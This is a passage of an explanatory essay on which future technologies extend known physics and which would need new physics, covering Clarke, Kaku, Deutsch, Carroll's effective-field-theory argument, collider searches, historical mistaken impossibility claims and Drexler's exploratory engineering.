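# Which future technologies extend what we have, and which would need new physics

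## What does it mean for a technology to need new physics?

Some future technologies would extend what engineers can already do, while others could exist only if the known laws of physics turned out to be wrong or incomplete. People have misjudged the difference in both directions. Scientists declared aeroplanes impossible, and inventors spent their lives on engines that could never run. Part of the difficulty is that "impossible" can mean several different things.

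"Known physics" means the laws that experimenters have tested so far, within the range of conditions where they have tested them. A law that has held in every laboratory on Earth may not hold at the centre of a black hole. "New physics" means particles, forces or laws that present theory does not contain, or a breakdown of present theory somewhere physicists thought it held. A technology needs new physics if no machine built on known physics could do the job. A technology that doesn't need new physics may still take a long time to build, or never be built.

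### Four ways of being out of reach

Some proposals are impossible because they contradict themselves. One example is a program that can examine any other program, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write such a checker. If someone did, another programmer could build it into a program that asks the checker about itself and does the opposite. That program would stop if the answer was "runs for ever" and loop if the answer was "stops", so either answer would be wrong. In *The limits of technological potential*, Polansky cites this "halting problem" as a case where people can prove an impossibility outright. They can do so because the problem has an exact mathematical statement, which few proposals for machines have.

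A natural law can forbid a proposed technology. The standard example is a perpetual motion machine, which would give out more energy than it takes in. The physicist David Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, compares two true explanations of why such a machine fails. One is that it would violate the conservation of energy, and the other is that a particular axle exerts too little torque on a particular wheel. An inventor who understood only the problem with the axle might keep modifying the machine for years, whereas the conservation law rules out every modification.

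A proposal can also break no physical law but be beyond the engineering of its day. Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century and never finished one. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke blamed the lack of machine tools precise enough to cut the gears, in a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). Babbage's biographer thought the design would doubtless remain "a theoretical possibility" forever. The Science Museum in London now has a working version of his simpler calculator, the Difference Engine.

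Finally, engineers may know how to do something that costs too much. Particle accelerators can turn other elements into gold, but only a few atoms at a time and at a cost far above the gold's value. People can easily mistake a high cost for a physical prohibition. Polansky lists "no iron to gold device" alongside the speed of light among the limits that physics sets, although the reason he gives is the energy required. The difference matters because a technology that is too expensive now may become affordable within a decade, but one proven to be self-contradictory will never be possible.

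### Three attempts to sort the future

Clarke published *Profiles of the Future* in 1962 and revised it three times, the last in 1999. Arsov (2025) reproduces extracts from the 1999 edition in *Quotes*. In them, Clarke describes his aim as marking the boundaries within which possible futures must lie, and writes that he is concerned "with what, not with when". The book is best known for three laws. The first is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. The second is that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go past them into the impossible. The third is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic".

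The two errors Clarke diagnosed in past forecasters are more useful than his laws. One is a failure of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts and still cannot see where they lead. Clarke's main example is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued at the start of the twentieth century that no combination of known substances, known machinery and known forces could make a practical flying machine. He published this at about the time the Wright brothers were mounting a petrol engine on wings. Newcomb allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as the neutralisation of gravity, might make flight possible, so he believed, in effect, that it needed new physics.

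Mistaken claims that a technology is impossible seldom come from bad arithmetic. In 1926 a Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500, and concluded that shooting at the Moon was basically impossible. His escape figure is right, but the fuel does not have to escape too. It can burn near the ground, as long as its energy goes into the payload. Bickerton had shown only that a rocket would need at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound it sent away. Clarke's category also includes mistakes about cost. He quotes another astronomer, William Pickering, who wrote a few years after the first flights that crossing the Atlantic by air would cost too much for anyone who could not afford a yacht (Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017).

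Clarke thought a failure of imagination less blameworthy. The forecaster handles all the available facts correctly, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the stars, and the spectroscope proved him wrong. Clarke also imagines telling a scientist of about 1890 that two lumps of uranium 235, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. The scientist would answer that energy has to come from somewhere, go through the candidates (chemical reactions, batteries, springs, compressed gas, flywheels), and point out that the figure is more than a million times what the best chemical reaction could supply. He would be right about energy conservation, which survived the discovery of nuclear fission,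 but his list of places where energy can be stored would be incomplete.

Clarke used "failure of imagination" loosely. He also applied it to a British post office engineer who saw no use for the telephone in a country with plenty of messenger boys. The engineer had misjudged what people would do with the device, but he had made no mistake about physics.

Clarke's first law is a poor way to sort proposals, because it depends on who is speaking rather than on what they claim. Taken literally, it would count against any elderly physicist who calls perpetual motion impossible. Clarke cannot have meant that, because he used perpetual motion as his example of a "wild-and-woolly dream", in contrast to the electric light bulb, which experts had wrongly dismissed. He was relying on a distinction between physical law and engineering that his laws do not contain. He also collected cases of scientists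 who wrongly called something impossible, without counting those who were right. The two errors are a better guide, partly because a reader can check for one of them. Anyone could have caught Bickerton's mistake in 1926, since the rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had already done the work properly, though on Clarke's account nobody could have caught Comte's.

The physicist Michio Kaku takes a more orderly approach in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), which sorts fifteen staples of science fiction by how they relate to the laws of physics. He summarises the scheme in a Prospect article, *The impossible made possible* (2008). Lippincott's review, *Theories of possibility*, reports that the book gives a longer timescale for Class II than the article does. The bookseller Fishpond lists the book's full contents.

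| Class | Standing with the laws of physics | Time Kaku attaches | Topics in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Breaks no known law | A few decades to a century | Force fields, invisibility, phasers and "death stars", teleportation, telepathy, psychokinesis, robots, extraterrestrials and UFOs, starships, antimatter |
| II | Does not seem to break any law | Centuries to millennia (article); millennia to millions of years (book) | Faster-than-light travel, time travel, parallel universes |
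| III | Breaks known laws | None in the article | Perpetual motion, precognition (seeing the future) |

Kaku, who puts invisibility in Class I, used to tell his optics students that it was impossible because of Snell's law, which governs how light bends as it passes from one material to another. In 2006 physicists at Duke University and Imperial College London hid an object from microwaves by surrounding it with rings of copper and other materials, with tiny circuits that steered the radiation around it. Kaku had assumed a uniform material, but the rings were not uniform. Like Bickerton, he had ruled out one method and wrongly concluded that no method could work.

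The scheme breaks down at Class II because of the word "seem". Kaku's article puts both the teleportation of a whole person and time machines made from wormholes, which are hypothetical tunnels through space and time, in this class. By 2008 physicists had already teleported photons and single atoms, meaning that they had transferred a particle's exact quantum state to another particle some distance away. Going from an atom to a person is an enormous increase in scale, and *Mission impossible*, a review in Physics World, describes Kaku as ambivalent about whether anyone will ever manage it, but no known law sets a maximum size. For the wormhole, Kaku concedes that the energy needed stretches the limits of what physicists know. Class II therefore gives the same timetable to a remote technology that known physics allows and to one that nobody knows to be possible.

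The timetable is a mistake. In *Book of the week*, the astrophysicist Joseph Silk (2008) reports about a million years for Class II and at least a billion for Class III. He also places access to parallel universes in Class III, though the contents list puts it in Class II. If known law forbids something, waiting does not bring it closer. It could happen only if the law is wrong, and nobody has a method for predicting when we would discover that.

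In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023), Deutsch claims that every physical transformation anyone could propose is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. His approach therefore has no middle class, and it doesn't use dates. He argues by contradiction. Suppose no law forbids a transformation, but no technology could ever achieve it, whatever anyone learned. This permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Every regularity in nature has an explanation, which would have to be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, contrary to the supposition. Deutsch told the website Edge that his theory fails if there is a third possibility.

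Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it or how long the device could keep its ability to do so. The resources supplied are part of the task, so whether it is possible can depend on how much energy is available. Relativity implies, for example, that turning half a kilogram of hydrogen into a kilogram of gold takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly seventeen months' output from a one-gigawatt power station. Any version of the task that supplies less energy is impossible, while one that supplies enough more is possible, though impractical.

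The premise that every regularity has an explanation is disputable, since it is a philosophical commitment that no experiment could establish. A more practical limit is that a task can be possible in Deutsch's sense and still never happen, which he accepts, whether through accident or through lack of knowledge or wealth. His argument therefore doesn't support Clarke's much stronger prediction that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it badly enough.

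The bigger difficulty is that Deutsch's dichotomy refers to the true laws of nature, and nobody has a complete list of those. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered; quantum theory began six years later. Deutsch holds that even the best theories may be false. In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Barnum (2012) uses this against some of Deutsch's other claims, noting that general relativity and quantum theory give apparently incompatible accounts of the world. The same point applies to the dichotomy. If Deutsch is right, every proposal has an answer, but he has not given a way to find it.

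He acknowledges part of this when he says that physics as now written can show that a task is impossible, but cannot show that one is possible until somebody has designed a device that performs it. He thinks past disputes over fusion power, quantum computers and immortality rested more on the participants' intuitions than on science. As a remedy, he proposes constructor theory, which would restate all of physics as principles about which transformations can and cannot be brought about. Some of these principles would guarantee that certain tasks are possible. The theory is unfinished. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) calls it a research programme, and *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still describes its goal as finding out which principles about information are fundamental and which belong only to the current theory.

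### Three verdicts

A workable sorting has to rest on what people can establish now, and three verdicts are enough.

Known physics allows a technology if every step relies on laws within the range where experimenters have tested them. A design or a working example firmly establishes this. Without either, "allowed" means only that nobody has found a conflict. A technology can be allowed even if it is difficult or expensive to build, so known physics allowed Babbage's engines in 1840 just as it does today.

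A technology needs new physics if known physics forbids it, meaning that any machine that did the job, however it was built, would break a law within its tested range. Known physics forbids perpetual motion for this reason. The requirement to cover every possible design matters most, because Newcomb, Bickerton and Kaku, as an optics lecturer, all made the mistake of ruling out less than they thought.

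It is not yet known whether the remaining proposals need new physics, because they depend on conditions in which present theory is untested. One example is a power station that draws on whatever happens to the matter at the centre of a black hole, since general relativity and quantum theory give no agreed account of what happens there. Until somebody tests the theory in those conditions, or in similar ones, confidence either way is misplaced.

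These verdicts apply equally to four widely discussed proposals: much longer human life, general AI (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), faster-than-light travel and time travel.

Verdicts of this kind depend on when they are made. In 1890, the right verdict on Clarke's two lumps of uranium was "undecided", because nobody had tested what goes on inside an atom. A scientist of the time would understandably have said "forbidden", because he did not know that atoms had an internal structure. The three verdicts are therefore only as reliable as physicists' knowledge of the limits of their own testing.

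## How well do we know the physics that sets the limits?

In 1890 physicists could not say where their laws stopped working, but today they may be able to for ordinary matter. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that we completely know the laws underlying everyday life, and know roughly where they might fail. If he is right, we already know the laws that limit much future technology, because engineers build nearly everything from ordinary matter under ordinary conditions.

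Carroll means only that one set of equations correctly describes the electrons, nuclei and forces that make up people, planets and machines. He does not think physics is nearly finished, and he says that understanding particles does little to help anyone understand psychology or economics.

### A theory with a stated range

Nothing in Newton's law of gravity shows where it fails. Astronomers could check it against the planets, but it might have broken down for very weak forces, fast objects or antimatter. People learned only through observation that it breaks down where gravity is strong.

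Quantum field theory, which treats particles as packets of energy in fields that fill all space, is different. In the 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson showed how to use such a theory without knowing what happens at very high energies. The physicist picks an energy Λ, called the cutoff, and folds everything that happens above it into the strengths of the interactions below it. The result is an effective field theory, which comes with a range of energies within which it should be accurate. For a single simple field φ, the potential energy looks like this:

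V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particles and the c's are plain numbers, which physicists expect to be neither huge nor tiny. The series is infinite, and its later terms can include the effects of undiscovered physics. But those terms are divided by powers of Λ, so in a process with energy E their effects are smaller by factors of E/Λ, then (E/Λ)², and so on. If Λ is 10¹¹ electronvolts (an electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt) and a chemical reaction has an energy of 10 eV, the first of these effects is smaller by a factor of ten billion.

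Weinberg argued in a 1996 talk, *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, that any theory obeying quantum mechanics will very probably look like a quantum field theory at low energies, provided that at those energies it also obeys special relativity and the principle that distant experiments give uncorrelated results. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody had stated it precisely, let alone proved it. String theory, for example, is not an ordinary quantum field theory underneath, but it looks like one at low energies.

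The theory that fits our world is the Core Theory. Wilczek (2015) uses this name in *Physics in 100 Years* for the accepted theories of the strong, weak, electromagnetic and gravitational forces taken together. Carroll's version combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. How far experiments have tested the theory depends on the energy each particle carries, not on the total energy. A moving train has a lot of energy, but each of its atoms has very little.

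| Process | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| A proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| The bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Energy to which colliders have tested the Core Theory | about 10¹¹ |

Protons at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collide with about 10¹³ eV, but the many particles inside them share that energy, so Carroll uses the lower figure. Everyday processes, even including the Sun's nuclear reactions, have energies a hundred times below that figure.

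The expectation that the c's are moderate numbers can be challenged. Dijkstra (2019), in *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics*, describes two serious violations of it: the mass of the Higgs boson and the cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space. He suggests that high and low energies may not separate as cleanly as effective field theory supposes. This is a real puzzle, but both quantities belong to terms that are not divided by Λ, and physicists can measure them. Carroll's argument requires only that the terms divided by Λ are not enormous, and he cites experiments that limit those terms directly.

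### Unknown particles and forces

Even if the known particles behave as the Core Theory predicts, something undiscovered might be acting on them. For example, an unknown particle could pass through us and affect the chemistry of the brain.

To rule this out, Carroll uses a feature of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle X can push on an electron by exchanging some carrier, Y. The same mathematics also describes an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilating into a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X. So if X affects ordinary matter, collisions of ordinary matter with enough energy can produce it. The more strongly X interacts, the more often it should appear.

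X would leave no track in a detector, because physicists would have noticed a particle with electric charge or a strong nuclear interaction long ago. They can still look for it indirectly. CERN's earlier collider, the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), produced Z bosons, heavy particles that carry the weak nuclear force and quickly decay. Each additional way of decaying shortens the Z's life, which widens the spread of its energy. Physicists at LEP used measurements such as this spread to work out how much of the decay was invisible, and expressed the result as the number of kinds of neutrino that would account for it. The Core Theory has three kinds, and they measured 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

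That was about two standard deviations too low, and the LEP teams turned out to have slightly misjudged how many collisions were taking place. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) traced part of the error to the dense particle bunches in the beams, which disturbed the measurement used to count collisions. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, then recalculated the rate of the reference process and got 2.9963 ± 0.0074. An unknown particle would push the count above three, so the correction leaves slightly more room for one. Even at two standard deviations, though, that room is only about one per cent of a neutrino species.

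Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as a neutrino does. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, although about ten trillion cross every square centimetre near the Earth each second, only about one will hit an atom in a given person's body over a lifetime. The evidence is most direct for particles that a Z boson can decay into, and Carroll points to further limits from other collider searches, some of which look for missing energy.

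Colliders could miss heavier particles, but astronomers know roughly how much dark matter there is, and unknown stable particles cannot have more total mass than that. The Solar System could therefore contain at most about three such particles of 10¹¹ eV per litre, compared with more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air.

That leaves forces whose carriers interact too feebly for a collider to find, but which add up over large objects. Gravity is like this, since nobody has detected a single graviton and yet the Earth holds us down. A "fifth force" of this kind could act on ordinary matter in only a few ways, because ordinary matter contains only electrons, protons and neutrons. Experimenters can look for one by measuring the forces between objects of different chemical composition. The limits Carroll uses come from a 2009 review by Eric Adelberger and colleagues, who work with torsion balances,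 which detect tiny twisting forces.

Any fifth force must be weaker than gravity at ranges above a tenth of a millimetre, and more than a thousand times weaker from a millimetre upwards. Gravity between two people standing a metre apart is only about the weight of 30 micrograms. The limits are much looser at shorter distances. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a force a billion times stronger than gravity could have gone undetected, but it would be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism, and stray electrical forces between atoms would swamp it. At the size of an atom, a new force must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

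### What the argument leaves out

Carroll excludes black holes, the surroundings of neutron stars, the early universe, dark matter and dark energy. The folk theorem also assumes that fields depart only slightly from empty space, so it does not cover strong gravity. The argument therefore neither supports nor rules out proposals for faster-than-light travel and time travel that rely on strongly bent spacetime or negative energy.

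Carroll also assumes that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold, and that the world is entirely physical. Experimenters have tested the first three very precisely, but any of them could turn out to be approximate. Locality here means that the field around an object is the sum of the fields its particles produce. If locality failed, a set of particles might produce a force when arranged as a brain and none when arranged as a cantaloupe. Carroll knows of nobody who has investigated this possibility carefully, and sees little reason to. Another loophole is that quantum measurements might not be as random as they look, an idea the physicist Roger Penrose has connected with consciousness.

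Quantum theory describes smooth, deterministic change between measurements but gives probabilities for the outcomes when somebody measures, and physicists have not reconciled the two descriptions. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) argues from this that the fundamental laws cannot be exact. The problem is real, but a technology could exploit it only if measured outcomes departed from the predicted probabilities, and the predictions have held wherever experimenters have checked them.

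*Spacetime emergence* (2024) raises the subtler objection that physicists talk about the "regime" of a theory without having the underlying theory that would justify such talk. This weakens the idea that an effective field theory specifies its own range. For technology, though, it is enough that physicists know from the theory to watch energy per particle, and from experiments how high an energy they have reached.

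Carroll tried out an earlier version of his argument on his blog, in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*. One reader commented that "everyday life" is a moving target, since future gadgets might use exotic phenomena. That is a fair criticism of the phrase, but the boundary that matters is about 10¹¹ eV per particle and weak gravity, which doesn't depend on the gadgets people use. Another reader argued that until someone can compute a living organism from the laws of physics, biology might be using an effect nobody has noticed, just as physicists ignorant of quantum mechanics might have thought photosynthesis needed nothing special. But those physicists would have had trouble explaining hot iron or glowing hydrogen, because quantum effects are present in all atoms. As in the cantaloupe loophole, an effect confined to living things would have to depend only on how particles are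 arranged, not on what they are.

### What follows for technology

Carroll thinks the old link between fundamental discoveries and new technology has largely gone. He writes that the last advance in fundamental physics with a practical use was arguably the 1947 discovery of the pion, a short-lived particle. Since then, engineers have found cleverer ways to use the particles and forces we already knew about. The particles still to be found either decay almost as soon as a multi-billion-dollar accelerator makes them or interact too weakly to be of much use.

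Most technologies that seem to depend on recent physics use physics that is decades old. Lasers and transistors rest on the quantum theory of the 1910s and 1920s. Satellite navigation has to correct its clocks for general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Quantum computers use quantum mechanics in a new way without changing it. Archaeologists have used muons from cosmic rays to look inside the Great Pyramid, but physicists discovered the muon in the 1930s.

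Neutrinos have come a little closer to practical use. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan first detected them in 1956, and physicists have since shown that a detector outside a nuclear reactor can track the reactor's power from the neutrinos it emits. In 2012 a group at Fermilab, near Chicago, used a neutrino beam to send the word "neutrino" through rock at about a tenth of a bit per second. Neither reactor monitoring nor communication by neutrino is in everyday use.

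Carroll's claim has one real counterexample. In 1957 physicists found that the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right, which counts as an advance in fundamental physics by Carroll's own definition because it was new dynamics at the level of quantum fields. Laboratories now depend on this asymmetry to study magnets, superconductors and battery materials. They implant muons, whose spins all point the same way because of the asymmetry, and track the spins by the direction in which the decay products fly out. The cutoff in Carroll's claim should therefore probably be 1957 rather than 1947, but the general claim stands, and the asymmetry is used in a research tool rather than an industry.

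Technology can still surprise us, because known particles can behave in ways nobody foresaw. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM in Zurich, found a ceramic that lost all electrical resistance at a higher temperature than any material then known. Many theorists had expected superconductivity to stop at around 30 degrees above absolute zero. Within a year other researchers had a ceramic that worked above 90 degrees, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. The ceramics superconduct by a different mechanism from the one the expected limit applied to. Physicists still don't agree on how that mechanism works, but nothing suggests that the ceramics contain anything except electrons and nuclei interacting electrically.

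*Emergence* (2025) points out that an effective theory can be useful even when nobody can derive it from a theory at a smaller scale, so engineers don't have to wait for an explanation. Similarly, an unexpected particle doesn't necessarily require new physics. In 2026 the LHCb collaboration at the LHC announced a particle called Bs0*(5700)0 with an unexpectedly low mass. It may be an exotic combination of quarks, but the quarks are familiar and the strong force binds them, so it is not new physics.

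Proposals that work through chemistry, biology, electronics or nuclear reactions, including those for computers and for lengthening human life, must therefore satisfy a known set of rules. The experiments above count heavily against any proposal that needs an undiscovered force between ordinary objects. If a bench-top device seems to show such a force, measurement error is the more likely explanation.

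### Physicists have thought they were nearly finished before

Michelson's claim in 1894 had a precedent. In 1888 Simon Newcomb, who later dismissed the flying machine, said that astronomers seemed to be fast approaching the limits of what they could know. Anyone who now claims to know all the laws relevant to daily life should expect critics to cite both men.

The age of the Sun is an instructive case. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, asked how long the Sun could have been shining. Chemical burning would have exhausted it within a few thousand years. The best energy source he knew was gravity, since a shrinking star turns gravitational energy into heat. The energy available is roughly GM²/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R its radius. This comes to about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules, which would last some 30 million years at the rate the Sun gives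 off light. Kelvin concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years, a limit far too short for many geologists and for Charles Darwin.

The Sun is in fact about 4.6 billion years old. It runs on nuclear fusion, which turns about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. Fusing a tenth of the Sun's hydrogen is enough to power it for about ten billion years. Like the scientist of 1890 whom Clarke imagined, Kelvin was right about energy conservation but did not know every source of energy. He had allowed for "sources now unknown to us", though he did not expect any.

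Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had less excuse when he told a meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". His reason was that splitting nuclei with protons used more energy overall than it released. His colleagues had split lithium nuclei this way the year before, and each split released far more energy than the proton brought in. But nearly all the protons missed, because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other.

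The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, read the newspaper report and was annoyed. He thought of the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard filed a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942.

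Rutherford had ruled out one method, as Bickerton had with his rocket. The question was still open in 1933, because the answer depended on a property of heavy nuclei that nobody had measured.

In both cases a limit failed because it depended on a list of what nature contains. Limits that come from general principles have lasted much better. Niels Bohr twice suggested that energy might be conserved only on average. Experiments refuted him the first time within about a year. The second time, around 1930, electrons from certain radioactive decays seemed to come out with energy missing. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle was carrying it away. Reines and Cowan detected that particle, the neutrino, 26 years later.

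One reason for this durability is a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918. It shows that energy is conserved whenever the laws governing a system do not change with time, so a new theory with unchanging laws also conserves energy. Another is that a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed the old one.

Principles can also turn out to be wrong. Chemists used to treat mass as separately conserved, but Einstein showed that it is a form of energy. In 1956, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested the symmetry between left and right for the weak force, and experiments in 1957 showed that the weak force violates it. Weinberg said he would bet heavily that baryon number, whose conservation keeps protons from decaying, is not exactly conserved either, with any violation strongly suppressed at low energies.

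New theories sometimes add limits as well. Newton's mechanics set no maximum speed, so a nineteenth-century engineer could have thought that faster-than-light travel only required enough thrust. Under relativity, no amount of thrust can accelerate a ship to the speed of light.

Carroll's claim is partly a list of what nature contains, so it is the kind of claim with the worse record. But physicists can now check the list. Kelvin had no way to search for unknown sources of energy, whereas collider physicists can use crossing symmetry to work out what an unknown ingredient of ordinary matter would look like. The physics of the 1890s also visibly failed to explain some ordinary things, such as the colour of hot objects. The known failures of the Core Theory today involve dark matter, the excess of matter over antimatter, and extreme gravity.

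### The search for new physics in 2025 and 2026

Physicists are looking hard for the point where the Standard Model fails. Wilczek predicted in 2015 that within a century they would observe the heavier partner particles that the theory of supersymmetry requires. The calculation that impressed him put their masses at around 10¹² eV. The LHC experiments have not found any of these particles.

Physicists can also look for particles too heavy to make. Such particles can slightly change how often known particles undergo rare processes, and physicists inferred the charm quark and the heavy top quark this way before anyone produced them. The LHCb collaboration (2026), in *Evidence for the decay $B^0 \to \mu^+ \mu^-$*, applied the method to the B⁰ meson, a particle containing a bottom quark. The Standard Model predicts that about one in ten billion B⁰ mesons decays into two muons. The team's data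 from 2024 and 2025 gave the first evidence for this decay from a single experiment, at a rate that agrees with the prediction. The University of Manchester's *Manchester physicists step closer to the 'Zeptoverse' after 42-year particle search* gives the significance as 3.2 standard deviations, short of the five that particle physicists require for a discovery. Rare decays of this general type can reveal the influence of particles at up to 10¹⁴ eV.

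A related decay fits the prediction less well. When a B⁰ turns into a K* meson and two muons, the products emerge at different angles than predicted, and the decay happens less often than predicted. The LHCb measurement is in *Comprehensive analysis of the $B^0\to K^{*0}\mu^+\mu^-$ decay* (2025). Juan Castella (2026), in *Recent results in $b \rightarrow s\,\ell\ell$ transitions at LHCb*, puts the disagreement at 4.0 or 4.1 standard deviations, depending on the software used for the prediction. *Model-independent measurement of the transversity amplitudes of the $B^0\to K^{*0}\mu^+\mu^-$ decay* (2026) reports that it reaches six standard deviations in fits that combine many such measurements. Scientific American calls the result one of the last remaining anomalies.

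The prediction is hard to calculate because quarks and gluons contribute in ways theorists cannot yet fully control. In a similar decay of the B⁺ meson, the disagreement is 4 standard deviations with one group's theoretical inputs and 1.6 with another's. In a different analysis of the K* decay, which tries to measure these contributions directly from the data, the key quantity is only 2.1 standard deviations from its predicted value. Juan Castella leaves both explanations open, and the LHCb team has recorded about three times as much data again since the measurements he describes. A new particle would be a great discovery, but it would be too heavy, and affect ordinary matter too weakly, to change what engineers can build.

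AI is increasingly used in this work. The search for the two-muon decay used a trained classifier to pick out an expected 26 B⁰ decays from a much larger background. At another LHC experiment, CMS, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and the first stage of selection can keep only about 0.3 per cent of the events. Physicists used to choose these events by deciding in advance what a new particle might look like. CMS's *Should we look elsewhere for new physics?* describes two machine-learning systems, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that learn what ordinary collisions look like and select unusual ones within tens of nanoseconds. They have collected more than 700 million events. As a check, physicists confirmed that Z bosons stood out in the AXOL1TL sample, although the system had been given no description of them. Physicists are now searching the data.

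CERN announced in October 2026 that it would work with the French company Mistral to build FLARE, a large general-purpose model for collider data. CERN's AI lead, Maurizio Pierini, called the project "high-risk, high-gain" (Duncombe, 2026, *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*).

AI agents can already do much of the analysis. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that planned, ran and wrote up measurements on public data from LEP and the LHC. One of these measurements, of the patterns inside sprays of particles, had never been made with LEP data before. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), physicists worked alongside an agent on another LEP measurement. The corrected neutrino count showed that reanalyzing old collider data can be worthwhile, and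 agents make this much easier. None of these systems has yet found new physics.

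## How can a machine nobody can build yet be shown to be possible?

Finding no conflict with known physics is weak evidence that a machine could work, because the conflict may lie in a part nobody has thought about. Deutsch's answer was that somebody has to design the device. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had already developed this into a method he calls exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to design machines that nobody can build yet, to find out what is possible. He described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about machines the size of molecules, which he reissued with new material as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). He also wrote a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

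In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler asks what is possible, what is achievable and what is desirable. Exploratory engineering deals only with the first question, and natural law limits what is possible. What people can achieve also depends on where they start and how technologies compete, and what they should want depends on their hopes and fears.

### Margins instead of exact laws

To test a theory, a scientist needs a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. If one theory predicts that a steel has a strength of 400 units and another predicts 500, the scientist has to find out which is wrong. An engineer whose bridge needs a strength of 100 can use either theory, because the engineer only needs to know that the strength exceeds the load, and a large enough safety margin makes the exact value irrelevant.

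Ten plausible ways to make a bearing improve the odds that one of them will work, because a design problem can have many right answers. A scientific question usually has only one, so ten rival theories show that nobody knows it. Drexler discusses this in the appendix on method in *Nanosystems*, under a heading that includes the phrase "confidence from 'uncertainty'".

The same appendix distinguishes upper from lower bounds. An upper bound says that no machine can do better than some figure, so proving one means accounting for every possible machine, which Newcomb and Bickerton failed to do. Drexler aims for lower bounds because a single sound design is enough to show that a machine can do at least that well. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quotes two of Drexler's rules in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejects any device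 that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted models.

He also chooses parts because he can model them. Drexler (2013) explains in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that small errors in a simulation matter little for stiff structures whose atoms form a dense network of strong bonds, as in diamond. Floppy molecules such as proteins are much harder to predict. But the stiff structures are among the hardest to make, so at present an engineer has to choose between parts that are practical to make in the laboratory and parts that can be modeled reliably. A design that uses stiff parts can therefore be sound without showing anyone how to start building it.

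Drexler separates what a machine could do from when someone will build it. Nobody can predict a scientific discovery without already knowing it, so his designs use only existing science. Physical law then determines what the machine could do, whoever builds it. The date depends on money, rivalry and luck, and *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a 1991 Foresight Institute book chapter that Drexler co-wrote, denies that anyone can calculate a timetable from natural law. The dates he has offered do not come from this method.

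### Leonardo and the birds

Drexler's example is Leonardo da Vinci, who designed workable chain drives and ball bearings, though nobody built working ones in his lifetime. He could design them because he could see how a chain pulls and how a ball rolls. The main obstacle to building them was the metalworking of his day.

He also drew a bird-like flying machine powered by its pilot's muscles, and according to The Henry Ford's *From Sketch to Sky*, he thought it was his greatest idea yet. But he had no theory of lift and drag, so he could not work out whether wings of a given size would hold a man up.

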